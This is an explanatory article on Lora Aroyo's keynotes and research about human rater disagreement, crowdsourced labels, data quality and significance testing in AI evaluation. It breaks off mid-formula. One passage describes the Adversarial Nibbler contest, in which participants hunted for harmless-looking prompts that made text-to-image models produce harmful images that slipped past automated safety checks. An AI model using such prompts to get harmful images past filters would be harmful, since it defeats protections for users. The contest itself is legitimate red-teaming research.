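# Lora Aroyo's keynotes and public talks on human judgment in AI

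## Who Lora Aroyo is and what her talks are about

Lora Aroyo is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how people judge the data that AI systems learn from. Since the early 2010s, she has argued in papers and at conferences that when people disagree about how to label a sentence, a picture or a chatbot's reply, their disagreement carries information. She thinks researchers should preserve that disagreement instead of keeping only the majority's label.

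Aroyo earned a master's degree in computer science at Sofia University and a doctorate at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. At VU University Amsterdam she became a full professor and headed the User-Centric Data Science group, where she worked on semantic search, recommendation systems and online multimedia collections, often for cultural heritage and interactive television. She was also a visiting researcher at IBM, whose Watson system had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The Watson team needed labelled medical data to adapt the system to medicine. She and the team developed CrowdTruth, a method that uses patterns of disagreement among raters to score the items, the raters and the labels.

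She moved to Google between the summer of 2018 and June 2020, when ACM Sacramento's talk announcement, *Data Science for Smart Culture* (2020), introduced her as a research scientist at Google Research in New York. According to her Google Research staff profile, *Lora Aroyo*, she now leads a Google DeepMind team called Data Excellence for Evaluating Responsibly and has led safety evaluations of Gemini, Google's main family of models. "Data excellence" is her term for deliberately designing, measuring and maintaining data quality, rather than repairing it after something fails. Her own team's work depends on human judgments, so she criticizes how the industry collects them as an insider.

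### How a label comes about

A rater, also called an annotator, is a person who labels or judges an item, such as a sentence, image or conversation. Some raters are experts, like doctors, but many more are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk. The rater reads the instructions, looks at the item and picks from a short list of answers, often just yes and no. Since any one rater may make a mistake, researchers usually give the same item to several. Three to five is typical, according to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a written account of one of Aroyo's talks.

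Researchers then have to combine those answers into one. The simplest rule is the majority vote. Expectation maximisation is more elaborate because it estimates the raters' reliability as well as the answers. It starts from the majority labels, scores each rater by how often they match those labels, gives the reliable raters more weight, works out new labels, and repeats until nothing changes. Alternatively, researchers can use an expert's answer. A gold label is a single answer, usually set by experts, against which researchers score everyone else's.

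Researchers also use gold labels to screen workers, mixing items with known answers into their queues and dropping those who get them wrong. They had reason to check. Kittur and colleagues found in 2008 that almost half of the responses in their Mechanical Turk studies were uninformative (empty of meaning, unconstructive, or copied and pasted), as Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) recall in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, a review of twelve years of crowdsourcing research. Checco and colleagues later showed that workers can game the gold questions too.

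The final labels together form the ground truth, the set of labels that researchers treat as correct. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. In testing, the model labels items that were held back from training, and researchers count how many of its labels match the ground truth. Accuracy is the share that match. Precision is the share of the items the model marked "yes" that are also marked "yes" in the ground truth. Recall is the share of the items marked "yes" in the ground truth that the model also marked "yes". The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

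Aroyo (2017) began *Disrupting the Semantic Comfort Zone* by complaining that the familiar metrics require a definite right answer for every item, so that someone can judge whether the machine was correct.

Before trusting a ground truth, researchers often report inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often raters give the same label, usually with a correction for chance. A common form is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

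where $P_o$ is the agreement that the researchers observed and $P_e$ is the agreement they would expect from chance. Suppose two raters each call 90% of conversations safe. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 91% therefore gives a κ of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfection.

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters, measured by a low κ, as a fault to remove. Aroyo, Dumitrache and colleagues (2018), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the Sixth AAAI Conference*, write that crowdsourcing researchers mostly blamed low-quality workers and tried to cancel out the noise with statistics after collecting the labels. Others rewrote the task instructions until raters stopped disagreeing.

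Language models now do much of this work. Oppenlaender and colleagues write that generative AI can complete many tasks that once went to human crowds, and that researchers worry about crowd workers handing their tasks to it. Human judgment is still needed to check whether a model labels well, usually by comparing its labels with a set made by people.

### Six to four and ten to nothing

In her 2023 talk, Aroyo showed pictures and asked her audience whether they would label each one as a guitar. AIhub reports that this was not at all simple to decide. For example, ten raters might judge each of two such photographs.

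| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who say "guitar" | 6 | 10 |
| Raters who say "not a guitar" | 4 | 0 |
| Label after a majority vote | guitar | guitar |
| Pairs of raters who agree | 21 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

The ground truth labels both photographs "guitar", so nobody who uses the data can tell them apart by their labels. Yet two raters picked at random from the ten are slightly more likely to disagree about photograph A than to agree.

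The loss matters when someone tests a model. Suppose one model labels B "guitar" and A "not a guitar", and a second model does the reverse. Each matches one of the two correct labels, so both have an accuracy of 50%, and a developer looking only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. But the first model matched 14 of the 20 human judgments and the second only 6, and the second model's wrong answer contradicted all ten people who judged B.

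Ten is also a generous number of raters. If you chose only three of the ten at random for photograph A, the majority would say "not a guitar" one time in three. One time in five, all three would agree, making the photograph look as clear-cut as B. At NeurIPS, Aroyo said that a statement to which 95% of a crowd says yes is likely to be much more certain than one to which 70% says yes. A single expert's yes or no would not show this difference.

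There is still a decent case for the majority vote. If the photograph does show a guitar, and each rater independently gets it right 80% of the time, then a vote among three raters is right about 90% of the time and a vote among five about 94%. In that case the four dissenters were wrong and the vote gave the right answer. Ten such raters would split exactly 6 to 4 on about 9% of items by chance, so we can't tell from the count alone whether photograph A is ambiguous. Aroyo gave three possible causes of disagreement between raters, which are that the example is ambiguous, the worker isn't doing the job properly, or the task is unclear. For her argument to hold, there must be some way to tell these causes apart, and ambiguous items must be common enough to matter.

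Ambiguous expressions seem to be common in language. At a 2018 workshop that Aroyo co-chaired, researchers presented early results from Phrase Detectives, an online game whose players label what expressions in a text refer back to. Aroyo and colleagues report that about half of the expressions players had labelled had at least two interpretations with more supporters than opponents. Careless clicking is unlikely to produce a second interpretation that most of the players who considered it accept.

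Medical images are a harder case for Aroyo, since a skin lesion either is or is not a melanoma. At the same workshop, Veronika Cheplygina described a comparison between the average of a crowd's labels for such lesions and the spread of those labels. The average performed best. The spread was still informative, but that is a more modest claim than saying disagreement is the better guide.

### The talks from 2013 to 2023

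Over these ten years Aroyo made much the same claim about different material. In 2017 she talked about sentences and the relations they express, in 2020 about artworks, videos and newspapers, and in 2023 about whether a chatbot's conversation is safe. The wording also changed little. The organisers of the 2018 workshop wrote of researchers who treat disagreement "as signal, rather than noise", and in her 2023 abstract, on her Google Research profile, disagreement "needs to be treated as signal and not noise".

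Her first audiences were Semantic Web researchers, who try to publish knowledge on the web in a form that machines can process. Her later audiences were at HCOMP, the conference on human computation and crowdsourcing, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. On several occasions she organised, edited or chaired instead of giving a talk.

- October 2013, International Semantic Web Conference (ISWC), Sydney. Aroyo co-organised the first workshop on crowdsourcing the Semantic Web. The papers survive in full: Acosta, Aroyo and colleagues (2013), in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Crowdsourcing the Semantic Web*, accepted nine of twelve submissions, two of them with Aroyo among the authors.
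- 2014, ISWC. She presented a paper on the CrowdTruth software. The video, *Crowd Truth* (2014), survives with its abstract.
- Late May 2017, Extended Semantic Web Conference (ESWC), Portorož, Slovenia. She gave a keynote, "Disrupting the Semantic Comfort Zone". The abstract survives, along with a 62-minute video that stands under "Keynote Talks" in *14th Extended Semantic Web Conference (ESWC), Portorož 2017* (2017).
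- 5 July 2018, HCOMP, Zürich. She co-organised and co-chaired the workshop on subjectivity, ambiguity and disagreement, and presented a paper there on detecting bias in news videos. Drazen Prelec of MIT and Brent Hecht of Northwestern University gave the workshop's keynotes. A written report survives.
- 18 June 2020, online. She spoke to ACM Sacramento, a local chapter of the computing society ACM, about using crowds to enrich cultural collections. The abstract survives, and in it she writes that there is "no single notion of truth, but rather a spectrum".
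- 25 to 29 October 2020, HCOMP, online, with Hilversum in the Netherlands as the nominal host. She was general chair with Elena Simperl of King's College London, as their invitation from HCOMP Publicity (2020), in *HCOMP2020*, shows. The theme was the quality of human-annotated datasets. The proceedings survive, and Underline's *Lora Aroyo*, a catalogue of recordings, includes the closing session and a workshop on data excellence.
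- 11 December 2020, NeurIPS, online. She gave an invited talk, "Data Excellence: Better Data for Better AI", within a workshop on crowd science. The schedule from NeurIPS (2020) allots it twenty minutes. The abstract survives, and so does the video, Aroyo (2020), in *Data Excellence*.
- 12 December 2023, NeurIPS, New Orleans. She gave an invited talk to the whole conference, Aroyo (2023), in *The Many Faces of Responsible AI*. Her Google profile calls it the opening keynote, and an attendee's notes, *NeurIPS 2023 Opening Keynote*, put it at 8:30 on the Tuesday morning. An abstract, a video and AIhub's report survive.
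- Undated, online. She gave a webinar for the Open Data Institute with the same title as the 2023 keynote. The ODI announcement promises thirty minutes of research followed by discussion, with Simperl in the chair. The abstract survives.

The NeurIPS website labels both of Aroyo's talks "Invited Talk", but the 2020 one was a short slot in a workshop, while the 2023 one opened the main programme.

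Underline's *Using Machine Learning in an Artistic Context* (2020), a page from the same catalogue of recordings, links to a keynote of 27 October 2020 on engagement and personalisation, listed under the names of Mounia Lalmas and Lora Aroyo. Aroyo was HCOMP's general chair that week, so she more probably introduced Lalmas than shared the keynote with her. None of these records shows Aroyo giving a main keynote at ISWC or HCOMP. Her Google profile doesn't mention one either, but it also leaves out her ESWC keynote, so the omission is weak evidence. Her 2023 speaker biography says she co-chairs HCOMP's steering committee, though HCOMP's *Organizing Committees* (2026) no longer lists her as a member.

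## 2013 to 2017: the case against a single right answer

According to the ESWC (2017) programme, Aroyo gave her keynote "Disrupting the Semantic Comfort Zone" on 1 June 2017. Her audience of Semantic Web researchers built databases in which a statement is either true or false. She argued that the people who label data often can't agree on which it is. She had been working on this since at least 2013 with Chris Welty, who left IBM's Watson group in 2014 and joined Google.

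### From expert systems to crowds

The keynote traced the history of AI from expert systems to crowds. To build an expert system, engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into rules. Machine learning replaced the rules with labelled examples, and specialists were too few and too expensive to label them all, so researchers turned to crowds. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that AI became an empirical science but kept an older ideal of truth, in which every example has one correct answer.

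They had run into this ideal while working on a machine-reading programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One task was relation extraction, which means deciding whether a sentence states, for example, that a drug treats a disease. *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (Aroyo and Welty, 2013) describes how experts labelled a few documents separately, compared their answers, argued, and then tightened the instructions until they agreed. Getting κ, a measure of agreement, above 0.60 for five medical relations took eight months and ten pages of instructions. Yet the disagreements hardly changed what people understood from an article. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement "is not noise but signal", a phrase Aroyo was still using ten years later.

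### Seven myths of human annotation

In the 2015 article, Aroyo and Welty list seven assumptions that they think data collectors have taken too far and suggest an alternative to each.

1. *There is one truth.* They would record the range of reasonable interpretations. One of their sentences links gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to signs of a fibrotic disease. Some raters chose "side effect" and others "cause", and most experts couldn't tell which relation the sentence expressed either.
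2. *Disagreement is bad.* They would measure it and trace it to its source.
3. *Detailed guidelines help.* They would keep instructions short and let raters choose what seems right to them. One set of guidelines from 2002 told raters to assume that people stay where they are. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital therefore counted as locating her in the capital.
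4. *One rater is enough.* They would use 15 to 20. Often a single rater sees more than 90% of a dataset, but in their experiments the spread of answers only settled at about 15 raters, and then stayed much the same up to 50.
5. *Experts are better.* They would use a crowd, which they found no worse and more inclined to read sentences literally.
6. *All examples are equal.* They would give clear examples more weight than confusing ones, both in training and in testing.
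7. *Labels stay valid forever.* They would keep collecting them. In a sentence about Osama bin Laden funding fighters against the Soviet army, they suggest, raters in the 1990s would have called him a hero and raters after 2001 a terrorist. They had only begun to study this.

Aroyo and Welty's own experiments give some support to detailed guidelines. In 2013, the crowd misused the label "diagnoses" because lay people understood the word differently from doctors. After Aroyo and Welty added a short definition and an example for each relation, the crowd's answers agreed with the experts'. They also removed labels such as "may treat", which raters kept confusing with "treats". In both cases they treated disagreement as a fault in the task and fixed it, much as people who write long guidelines do.

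The evidence against experts is also weaker than it looks. The 2013 report's finding that two experts agreed on only 30% of sentences comes from an early version of the task, which still offered "treats", "treated by" and "may treat" as separate answers. In the final version, two other experts judged which answers were reasonable for 90 sentences. Averaged over twelve relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79. The crowd's lead depends on one vague relation, "associated with", where the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without it, the experts lead by 0.84 to 0.80. The experts' top choice was reasonable every time, compared with 74% of the time for the crowd's.

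### Three sources of disagreement and one score

Aroyo and Welty borrowed a triangle from Ogden and Richards to work out where a disagreement comes from. In 1923, Ogden and Richards had described meaning as a relation between a sign, the thing it refers to and the person interpreting it. In relation extraction, disagreement can come from the sentence (the sign), the rater (the interpreter) or the list of relations (which supplies the things referred to).

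Researchers give each sentence to many raters, and each rater many sentences, to tell whether disagreement comes from the sentence, the rater or the label. If raters who usually agree split over one sentence, the sentence is probably unclear. A rater who disagrees with the others on most sentences is probably careless. If raters disagree about one label across all the sentences, the label is probably at fault. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a later version of the method, keeps this model and calls it the triangle of disagreement.

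The scoring starts from a simple count. Each rater may choose several labels, and each choice adds 1 to that label's total. The totals for an item form a vector $V$, with one dimension per label. The score of a label $r$ is the cosine of the angle between this vector and the label's own axis:

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{V_r}{\sqrt{\sum_k V_k^2}}$$

A label's score is 1 if every rater chose only that label, and 0 if nobody chose it. On Aroyo's music slide, raters chose among moods and "other" for a piece of music. The vector's length is √163, or about 12.8.

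| Label | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mood 1 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Mood 2 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Mood 3 | 6 | 0.47 |
| Mood 4 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Mood 5 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Other | 8 | 0.63 |

A majority vote would return "other" and discard the remaining votes. The vector keeps four moods that a fair number of people chose, and it also suggests that the list of moods doesn't suit this piece. Aroyo and Welty drew the same conclusion about one of their lists of medical relations when "other" was the most popular choice.

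They view the score as the probability that a sentence expresses a relation, but it isn't a probability. If half the raters choose one label and half another, both labels score 0.71. The score also depends on how the dissenters vote. Six of the ten raters called Photograph A a guitar and the other four agreed on a different instrument, so "guitar" scores 0.83. If those four had each named a different instrument, "guitar" would score 0.95. That may be sensible, since four people who agree on a rival answer are better evidence of ambiguity than four who all give different answers.

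Aroyo and Welty also score the raters. One score is the average cosine between a rater's answers and everyone else's, and another measures how often the rater agrees with each of the others individually. Before calculating these scores, they set aside the least clear sentences so that raters aren't penalized for getting them. They report that these measures are more than 90% effective at finding low-quality raters. There is some tension in a method that encourages disagreement but removes people who disagree consistently. On these measures, a lone rater who reads more carefully than the crowd would look the same as a careless one.

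### Antibiotics and typhus

Aroyo's best illustration was a set of three sentences that mention antibiotics and typhus. An expert labeled all three the same way, but the crowd's answers differed from one sentence to the next. One sentence calls antibiotics "the first line treatment" for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Another says that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Raters split between "treats" and "prevents" on that one. You can infer from the shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it outright.

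Antibiotics do treat typhus, and the raters disagreed only about whether a particular sentence said so. That question matters to anyone training a machine to find facts in text. Experts tend to misjudge it because they already know the fact. For example, experts marked a sentence as expressing "causes" when it stated only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease.

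An independent experiment supports this use of disagreement. Li, Good and Su (2015), in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, gave a crowd 60 drug-disease relations that three experts had already labelled. Where all three experts had agreed, the crowd's average agreement was 92%, and its answer matched theirs in all 20 cases. Where only two had agreed, the crowd's average agreement fell to 50%. The crowd disagreed more over the sentences that had divided the experts, which random clicking wouldn't produce.

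In the keynote's abstract, Aroyo proposed that an item on which raters disagree will also be harder for a machine to classify. She needed a trained model to test this.

### A crowd against a medical student

One of her slides compared three sets of labels for training the same classifier. The precision, recall and F-measure below come from *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017).

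| Source of training labels | Slide: score | Slide: cost | Paper: precision | Paper: recall | Paper: F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 crowd workers, CrowdTruth score | 0.642 | $0.66 | 0.565 | 0.743 | 0.642 |
| One expert | 0.638 | $2.00 | 0.672 | 0.604 | 0.638 |
| One crowd worker | 0.492 | $0.08 | 0.495 | 0.473 | 0.483 |

The slide's scores are F-measures for one relation, "cause". The sample was 975 sentences from medical abstracts, and the costs are per sentence. The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken a licensing exam, and each sentence had only one expert reader. The single crowd worker scored 0.483 in the paper, slightly lower than on the slide.

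The crowd's price is doubtful. Dumitrache and colleagues give it as $0.66 and also as two-thirds of the expert's $2.00, but $0.66 is only one third. *Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty), the first report of the experiment, lists three crowd tasks per sentence. Their payments add up to $1.25, or roughly two-thirds of $2.00. Fifteen workers at the slide's $0.08 each would cost $1.20, which also fits. Someone may have mistaken the ratio 0.66 for a price. The crowd was cheaper either way, but probably by less than the slide suggests.

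The 0.004 gap in F-measure between the crowd and the expert is too small to show that the crowd is better. Dumitrache and colleagues call the difference statistically significant (p = 0.016), and in their first report they conclude that crowd data is "at least as good, if not better than experts". But they used McNemar's test, which compares how many items two models get right, not their F-measures. Based on their precision and recall, for every 100 sentences that do express a cause, the crowd-trained model misses about 26 and raises about 57 false alarms, while the expert-trained model misses about 40 and raises about 29. That makes 83 errors against 69, so the significant difference probably favours the expert.

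For the relation "treat", the F-measures were 0.854 for the crowd and 0.832 for the expert, with no significant difference. Labels that a program had assigned from a medical database, without anyone reading the sentences, did just as well at 0.856. The crowd scored higher than those automatic labels for "treat" only when the researchers trained on all 3,984 sentences, by 0.880 to 0.736. For "cause", the crowd scored higher in both experiments, by 0.642 to 0.575 on the smaller sample and 0.640 to 0.619 on the full set. This is better evidence for paying a crowd than the comparison on the slide.

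The choice of test labels matters too. The researchers accepted a label when the crowd and the expert agreed on it, and the team that had developed CrowdTruth resolved the disagreements. The team removed 32 sentences for "cause" and 15 for "treat" because its members couldn't decide on a label. Dumitrache and colleagues point out that this put their own method at a disadvantage, since they had designed it for such sentences. The test also left out the cases on which Aroyo's argument depends most.

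The crowd and the experts also answered different questions. The experts, who were students, saw one relation and said whether it was present, while crowd workers chose from twelve relations plus "other" and "none". In 2013 Aroyo and Welty had noticed that experts who saw the expected relation leaned towards it, so they hid it from the crowd. Some of the experts' errors may therefore come from how the question was asked.

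It is also hard to tell how much preserving the disagreement helped. The score rose from 0.483 with one crowd worker to 0.642 with fifteen, but fifteen workers would probably have beaten one even with a plain majority vote. *Empirical methodology for crowdsourcing ground truth*, a later study, compares CrowdTruth with majority vote on medical relations, events in tweets, events in news and the interpretation of sounds. It concludes that measuring disagreement is essential for good data. This comparison is more relevant, but it covers the quality of the labels, not the performance of a classifier trained on them.

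Aroyo had predicted that machines would do better on clear sentences. To test this, Dumitrache and colleagues rescored the models so that unclear sentences counted for less. For "cause", the crowd-trained model's F-measure rose from 0.642 to 0.687 and the expert-trained model's from 0.638 to 0.658, as she had expected. The crowd-trained model's larger gain means less, because the same crowd scores shaped its training and weighted its test. Aroyo and Welty had conceded in 2013 that their approach "can be seen as self-promoting", since it widens the range of answers that count as correct.

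### Condorcet's jury and Galton's ox

In the keynote, Aroyo also drew on two classic arguments for trusting crowds. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each of $n$ voters (an odd number) is independently right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as voters join, as it did earlier for raters who were each right 80% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate when $p$ is below one half. If fifteen voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 21% of the time. In a less formal example, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of a slaughtered ox at a country fair, and the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight.

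Both arguments assume there is a correct answer. The ox had a weight that anyone could check on a scale. In Condorcet's formula, $p$ is the chance that a voter is right, which is meaningless without a correct answer. Aroyo can use these arguments to show that a crowd finds the truth cheaply, but not that there is no single truth.

Most of her numbers assume that there is a correct answer, as Condorcet and Galton did. An F-measure counts matches with correct labels, and an expert can only "see relations that aren't there" if there is a fact about what the sentence expresses. So the classifier comparison supports the claim that a crowd can roughly replace one medical student, at a lower price. Her more original claim is that some items are unclear and that disagreement helps to find them. The typhus sentences and the experiment by Li and colleagues are good evidence for this.

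Aroyo and Welty go much further when they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and is closest to agreement and consensus. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in a review of work on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, writing that the ground-truth paradigm rests on a "positivistic fallacy" and creates a "consensus trap". But nothing in the experiments shows that truth is relative, and one of Aroyo and Welty's own examples counts against it. In that example, from 2013, a sentence mentioned pneumonia twice, and raters had to judge the link between streptococcus and the first mention. Twelve of the fifteen raters chose "causes", a link stated only for the second mention, and the expert judges marked the crowd wrong. If truth were consensus, the twelve could hardly have been wrong, although Aroyo and Welty add that one might defend their reading.

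The same sentence conflicts with Condorcet's assumption that voters err independently. If each rater had an independent one-in-five chance of making this mistake, twelve or more of the fifteen would make it about once in a million times. The sentence misled them all in the same way, so asking more people wouldn't have helped.

Aroyo could maintain both parts of her argument by applying Condorcet to questions with one right answer, like the weight of an ox, and keeping the full spread of votes for questions like the mood of a song. She would then have to decide which kind of question she had before counting the votes, because a ten-to-five split looks the same for both.

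## 2018 to 2022: better data for testing AI

In Amsterdam, Aroyo had mostly worked on collecting labels for training classifiers. After she joined Google, she became more interested in the labels for testing them. A training algorithm can average over a few bad labels among many thousands. In a test, a bad label makes a right answer count as an error or a wrong one count as a success, and a company may use the result to decide whether to release a product. Yet Aroyo, Lease and colleagues point out in *Data Excellence for AI* (2021) that researchers still put more work into improving algorithms than data.

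### Data excellence

In 2018 Aroyo co-chaired an HCOMP workshop on what disagreement means. By 2020 she was asking how to build a good dataset. She ran a workshop on that question with Praveen Paritosh, Matthew Lease and Mike Schaekermann on 26 October 2020, and discussed it again that December in her NeurIPS talk on data excellence.

In the talk, Aroyo argued that researchers had spent a decade making data collection cheaper, faster and larger, and that quality had sometimes suffered. They treated human labels as definitive but rarely measured how good the labels were. Problems then began to appear, including biased datasets, misleading benchmarks and results that nobody could reproduce. People rushing to be first to market often overlooked whether a dataset was reliable or could be maintained. Good datasets existed only because particular people had been diligent. Aroyo didn't want the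 industry to be "at the mercy of individual exemplars", so she wanted it to write down what those people did and make it standard practice.

*DEW2020*, the call for papers for the 2020 Data Excellence Workshop, gives an economic reason why data quality suffers. In a "market for lemons", buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they won't pay extra for a good one and the honest sellers leave. Panos Ipeirotis, a co-founder of the HCOMP community, had warned in 2010 that crowdsourcing platforms work the same way. If the buyer of labels can't measure quality, careful workers earn no more than careless ones.

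The organisers modelled their remedy on software engineering. After small programming mistakes caused spacecraft to explode, programmers responded with code reviews, shared conventions and better tools. The organisers wanted similar practices for data before a comparable disaster happened. But a bad label in a test set is harder to notice than an explosion, because it only makes a score slightly wrong and nobody can tell without some other way to check.

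They named four things to check:

- *Maintainability.* Can people keep the data usable over time? That takes documentation and a clear owner.
- *Reliability.* Would collecting the data again give the same result?
- *Validity.* Do the data relate to anything outside themselves, as school grades should relate to how students do later?
- *Fidelity.* Do the data represent what users think they represent? Sentences from Wikipedia may be a poor guide to news articles.

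Inter-rater agreement only helps with reliability, and a useless dataset can still have plenty of it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their raters to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

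In 2021, Aroyo, Sambasivan, Kapania and three colleagues published *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They had interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and countries in East and West Africa who built AI systems for high-stakes uses such as detecting cancer, catching poachers and deciding on loans. The researchers defined a "data cascade" as a series of compounding events that starts with a problem in the data and does harm later on. For example, a team might train a model on sharp photographs and find out only after release that clinics take blurred ones. Of the 53 people interviewed, 49 (92%) had been through at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had been through two or more in a single project.

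Sambasivan and colleagues blame the field's usual practice of valuing work on models above work on data. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* describes the result as technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. The researchers interviewed only people in high-stakes fields and defined data cascades broadly, so the 92% isn't a rate for the whole industry. They also had no comparison group of teams that had designed their data carefully from the start, so the interviews support Aroyo's account of the problem better than her proposed solution.

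### A guitar, New Zealand and a wedding

Aroyo uses pictures of a guitar, New Zealand and a wedding to show that people disagree about labels for different reasons.

The guitar category is unclear, so people might disagree about whether it includes a toy guitar or a drawing of one. For New Zealand, the answer depends on what the label is for. Someone searching for holiday pictures may be happy to find a mountain lake under "New Zealand", but it would be unfair to test a model on whether it can identify the country from a lake. For the wedding, the answer depends on the rater's culture. A person who expects a white dress may not recognise a wedding where the bride wears red.

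A better definition would settle many disagreements about guitars, and stating the purpose would settle many about New Zealand, but neither would help much with the wedding. If raters were told to count only ceremonies with a white dress, they would probably agree very well, but a model that failed to recognize the wedding with the red dress would then pass the test.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (2021) argues that benchmarks contain too few difficult and ambiguous items, which leaves developers with "unknown unknowns", or failures they don't know to look for. Aroyo and colleagues therefore ran a public contest, CATS4ML, to find some, using Open Images, a Google collection of about nine million labelled pictures. Between January and April 2021, researchers and developers anywhere in the world could search the collection for adversarial examples, in this case real pictures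 that image classifiers would get wrong. The labels on the organisers' slides, *CATS4ML Challenge* (2021), include "lipstick", "construction worker" and "Thanksgiving".

The organisers published a new test set from the contest. *cats4ml dataset*, which describes it, calls the contest a first proof of concept and reports an immediate benefit for evaluation data. The organisers later had to sort through ambiguities in the submissions. Such ambiguities are awkward for a contest about errors, because if people can't agree whether a picture shows Thanksgiving, it isn't clear that the model got it wrong.

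Adversarial Nibbler, which Aroyo and colleagues launched in 2023, did the same for programs that generate images from text. Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced harmful images. Jessica Quaye, Aroyo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first round had collected more than 10,000 prompt-image pairs. People examined about 1,500 of them, and automated safety checks had passed 14% of the images that people considered harmful. Neither contest can show how often a model fails in ordinary use, since the participants were looking for failures.

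### How many raters?

On a later slide, Aroyo claims that fewer than six raters per item can't give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no difference. She doesn't name a test on the slide, but the number fits a two-sided sign test, which asks whether a split between two answers could have come from tossing a coin. If all $n$ raters give the same answer,

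$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Five unanimous raters therefore give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. A one-sided test, in which you choose beforehand which answer you expect to win, needs only five. If one of six raters dissents, p rises to 0.22, and you would need nine raters to get below 0.05 with a single dissenter.

All of this concerns a single item, but developers usually compare two models over a whole test set. Suppose 1,000 items have one rater each, and model A comes closer to the rater's answer on 540 of them and model B on 460. The same sign test, applied to the items, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

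Aroyo co-authored *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which examines how to get a trustworthy p-value from a single test set when both people and models vary in their answers. The researchers simulated test sets of 1,000 items, with five human responses per item on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the humans, while model B's answers were off by a random amount on each item. The researchers estimated p by resampling one test set many times, then compared the estimate with the true p, which they found by drawing thousands of fresh test sets. Methods that used several responses per item were generally more accurate than those that used one.

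The table gives the true p-values when model B was off by up to 0.1.

| How the models were compared | One response per item | Five responses per item |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items on which each model came closer | 0.007 | below 0.00001 |
| Average error | 0.11 | below 0.00001 |

A developer who counted items could tell the models apart with one response per item. A developer who compared average errors needed more than one, but five were plenty.

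So six isn't a real threshold, but Aroyo is probably right that most test sets have too few raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a similar simulator to real ratings of toxic and offensive comments. To compare average errors on 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, which few test sets have. They also found that a developer with a fixed budget might do better with fewer items and as many as 100 raters for each. If the developer is counting items, however, adding items helps more. Homan and colleagues contrast this with Lin, Mausam and Weld's 2014 argument that, for training data, labeling a new item once helps more than adding another label to an old one. If both are right, test data may need to be collected differently from training data.

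Even 25 may be too low. Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, although one person rates many items and may be strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater's behaviour across items, and finds higher p-values and a need for larger budgets.

### The same faces in three cities

A result can have a low p-value even if the raters were the wrong people to ask. If all the raters come from one city, adding more of them only gives a more certain estimate of what people in that city think. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) proposed a way to check whether agreement holds beyond the group that produced it.

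Wong and colleagues were also unhappy with how researchers interpret κ, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement. Journals often expect at least 0.6, but raters of toxic comments typically reach only 0.2 to 0.4, and many researchers had responded by not reporting agreement at all. They suggested having a second group label the same items and comparing the two groups, instead of holding one group to a fixed standard.

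Their measure, cross-kappa, takes one rater from group $X$ and one from group $Y$ for every comparison:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

For yes-or-no labels, $d_o$ is the share of these pairs that disagree about the same item. $d_e$ is the disagreement you would expect by chance, which is the share of pairs that disagree when you pair all the answers regardless of item.

Suppose two raters in each of two cities watch the same four videos and say whether the person looks content. In one city, both raters say yes to videos 1 and 2 and no to 3 and 4. In the other, both say yes to 1 and 3 and no to 2 and 4. Raters within each city agree perfectly, so both cities have a κ of 1, but these scores don't show how much the two cities' raters disagree with each other. They disagree about videos 2 and 3, half of the set, so $d_o$ is 0.5. Raters in each city say yes half the time, so $d_e$ is also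 0.5 and cross-kappa is 0.

Cross-kappa will also be low if the raters within each group disagree a lot. To correct for this, Wong and colleagues divide it by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal agreement:

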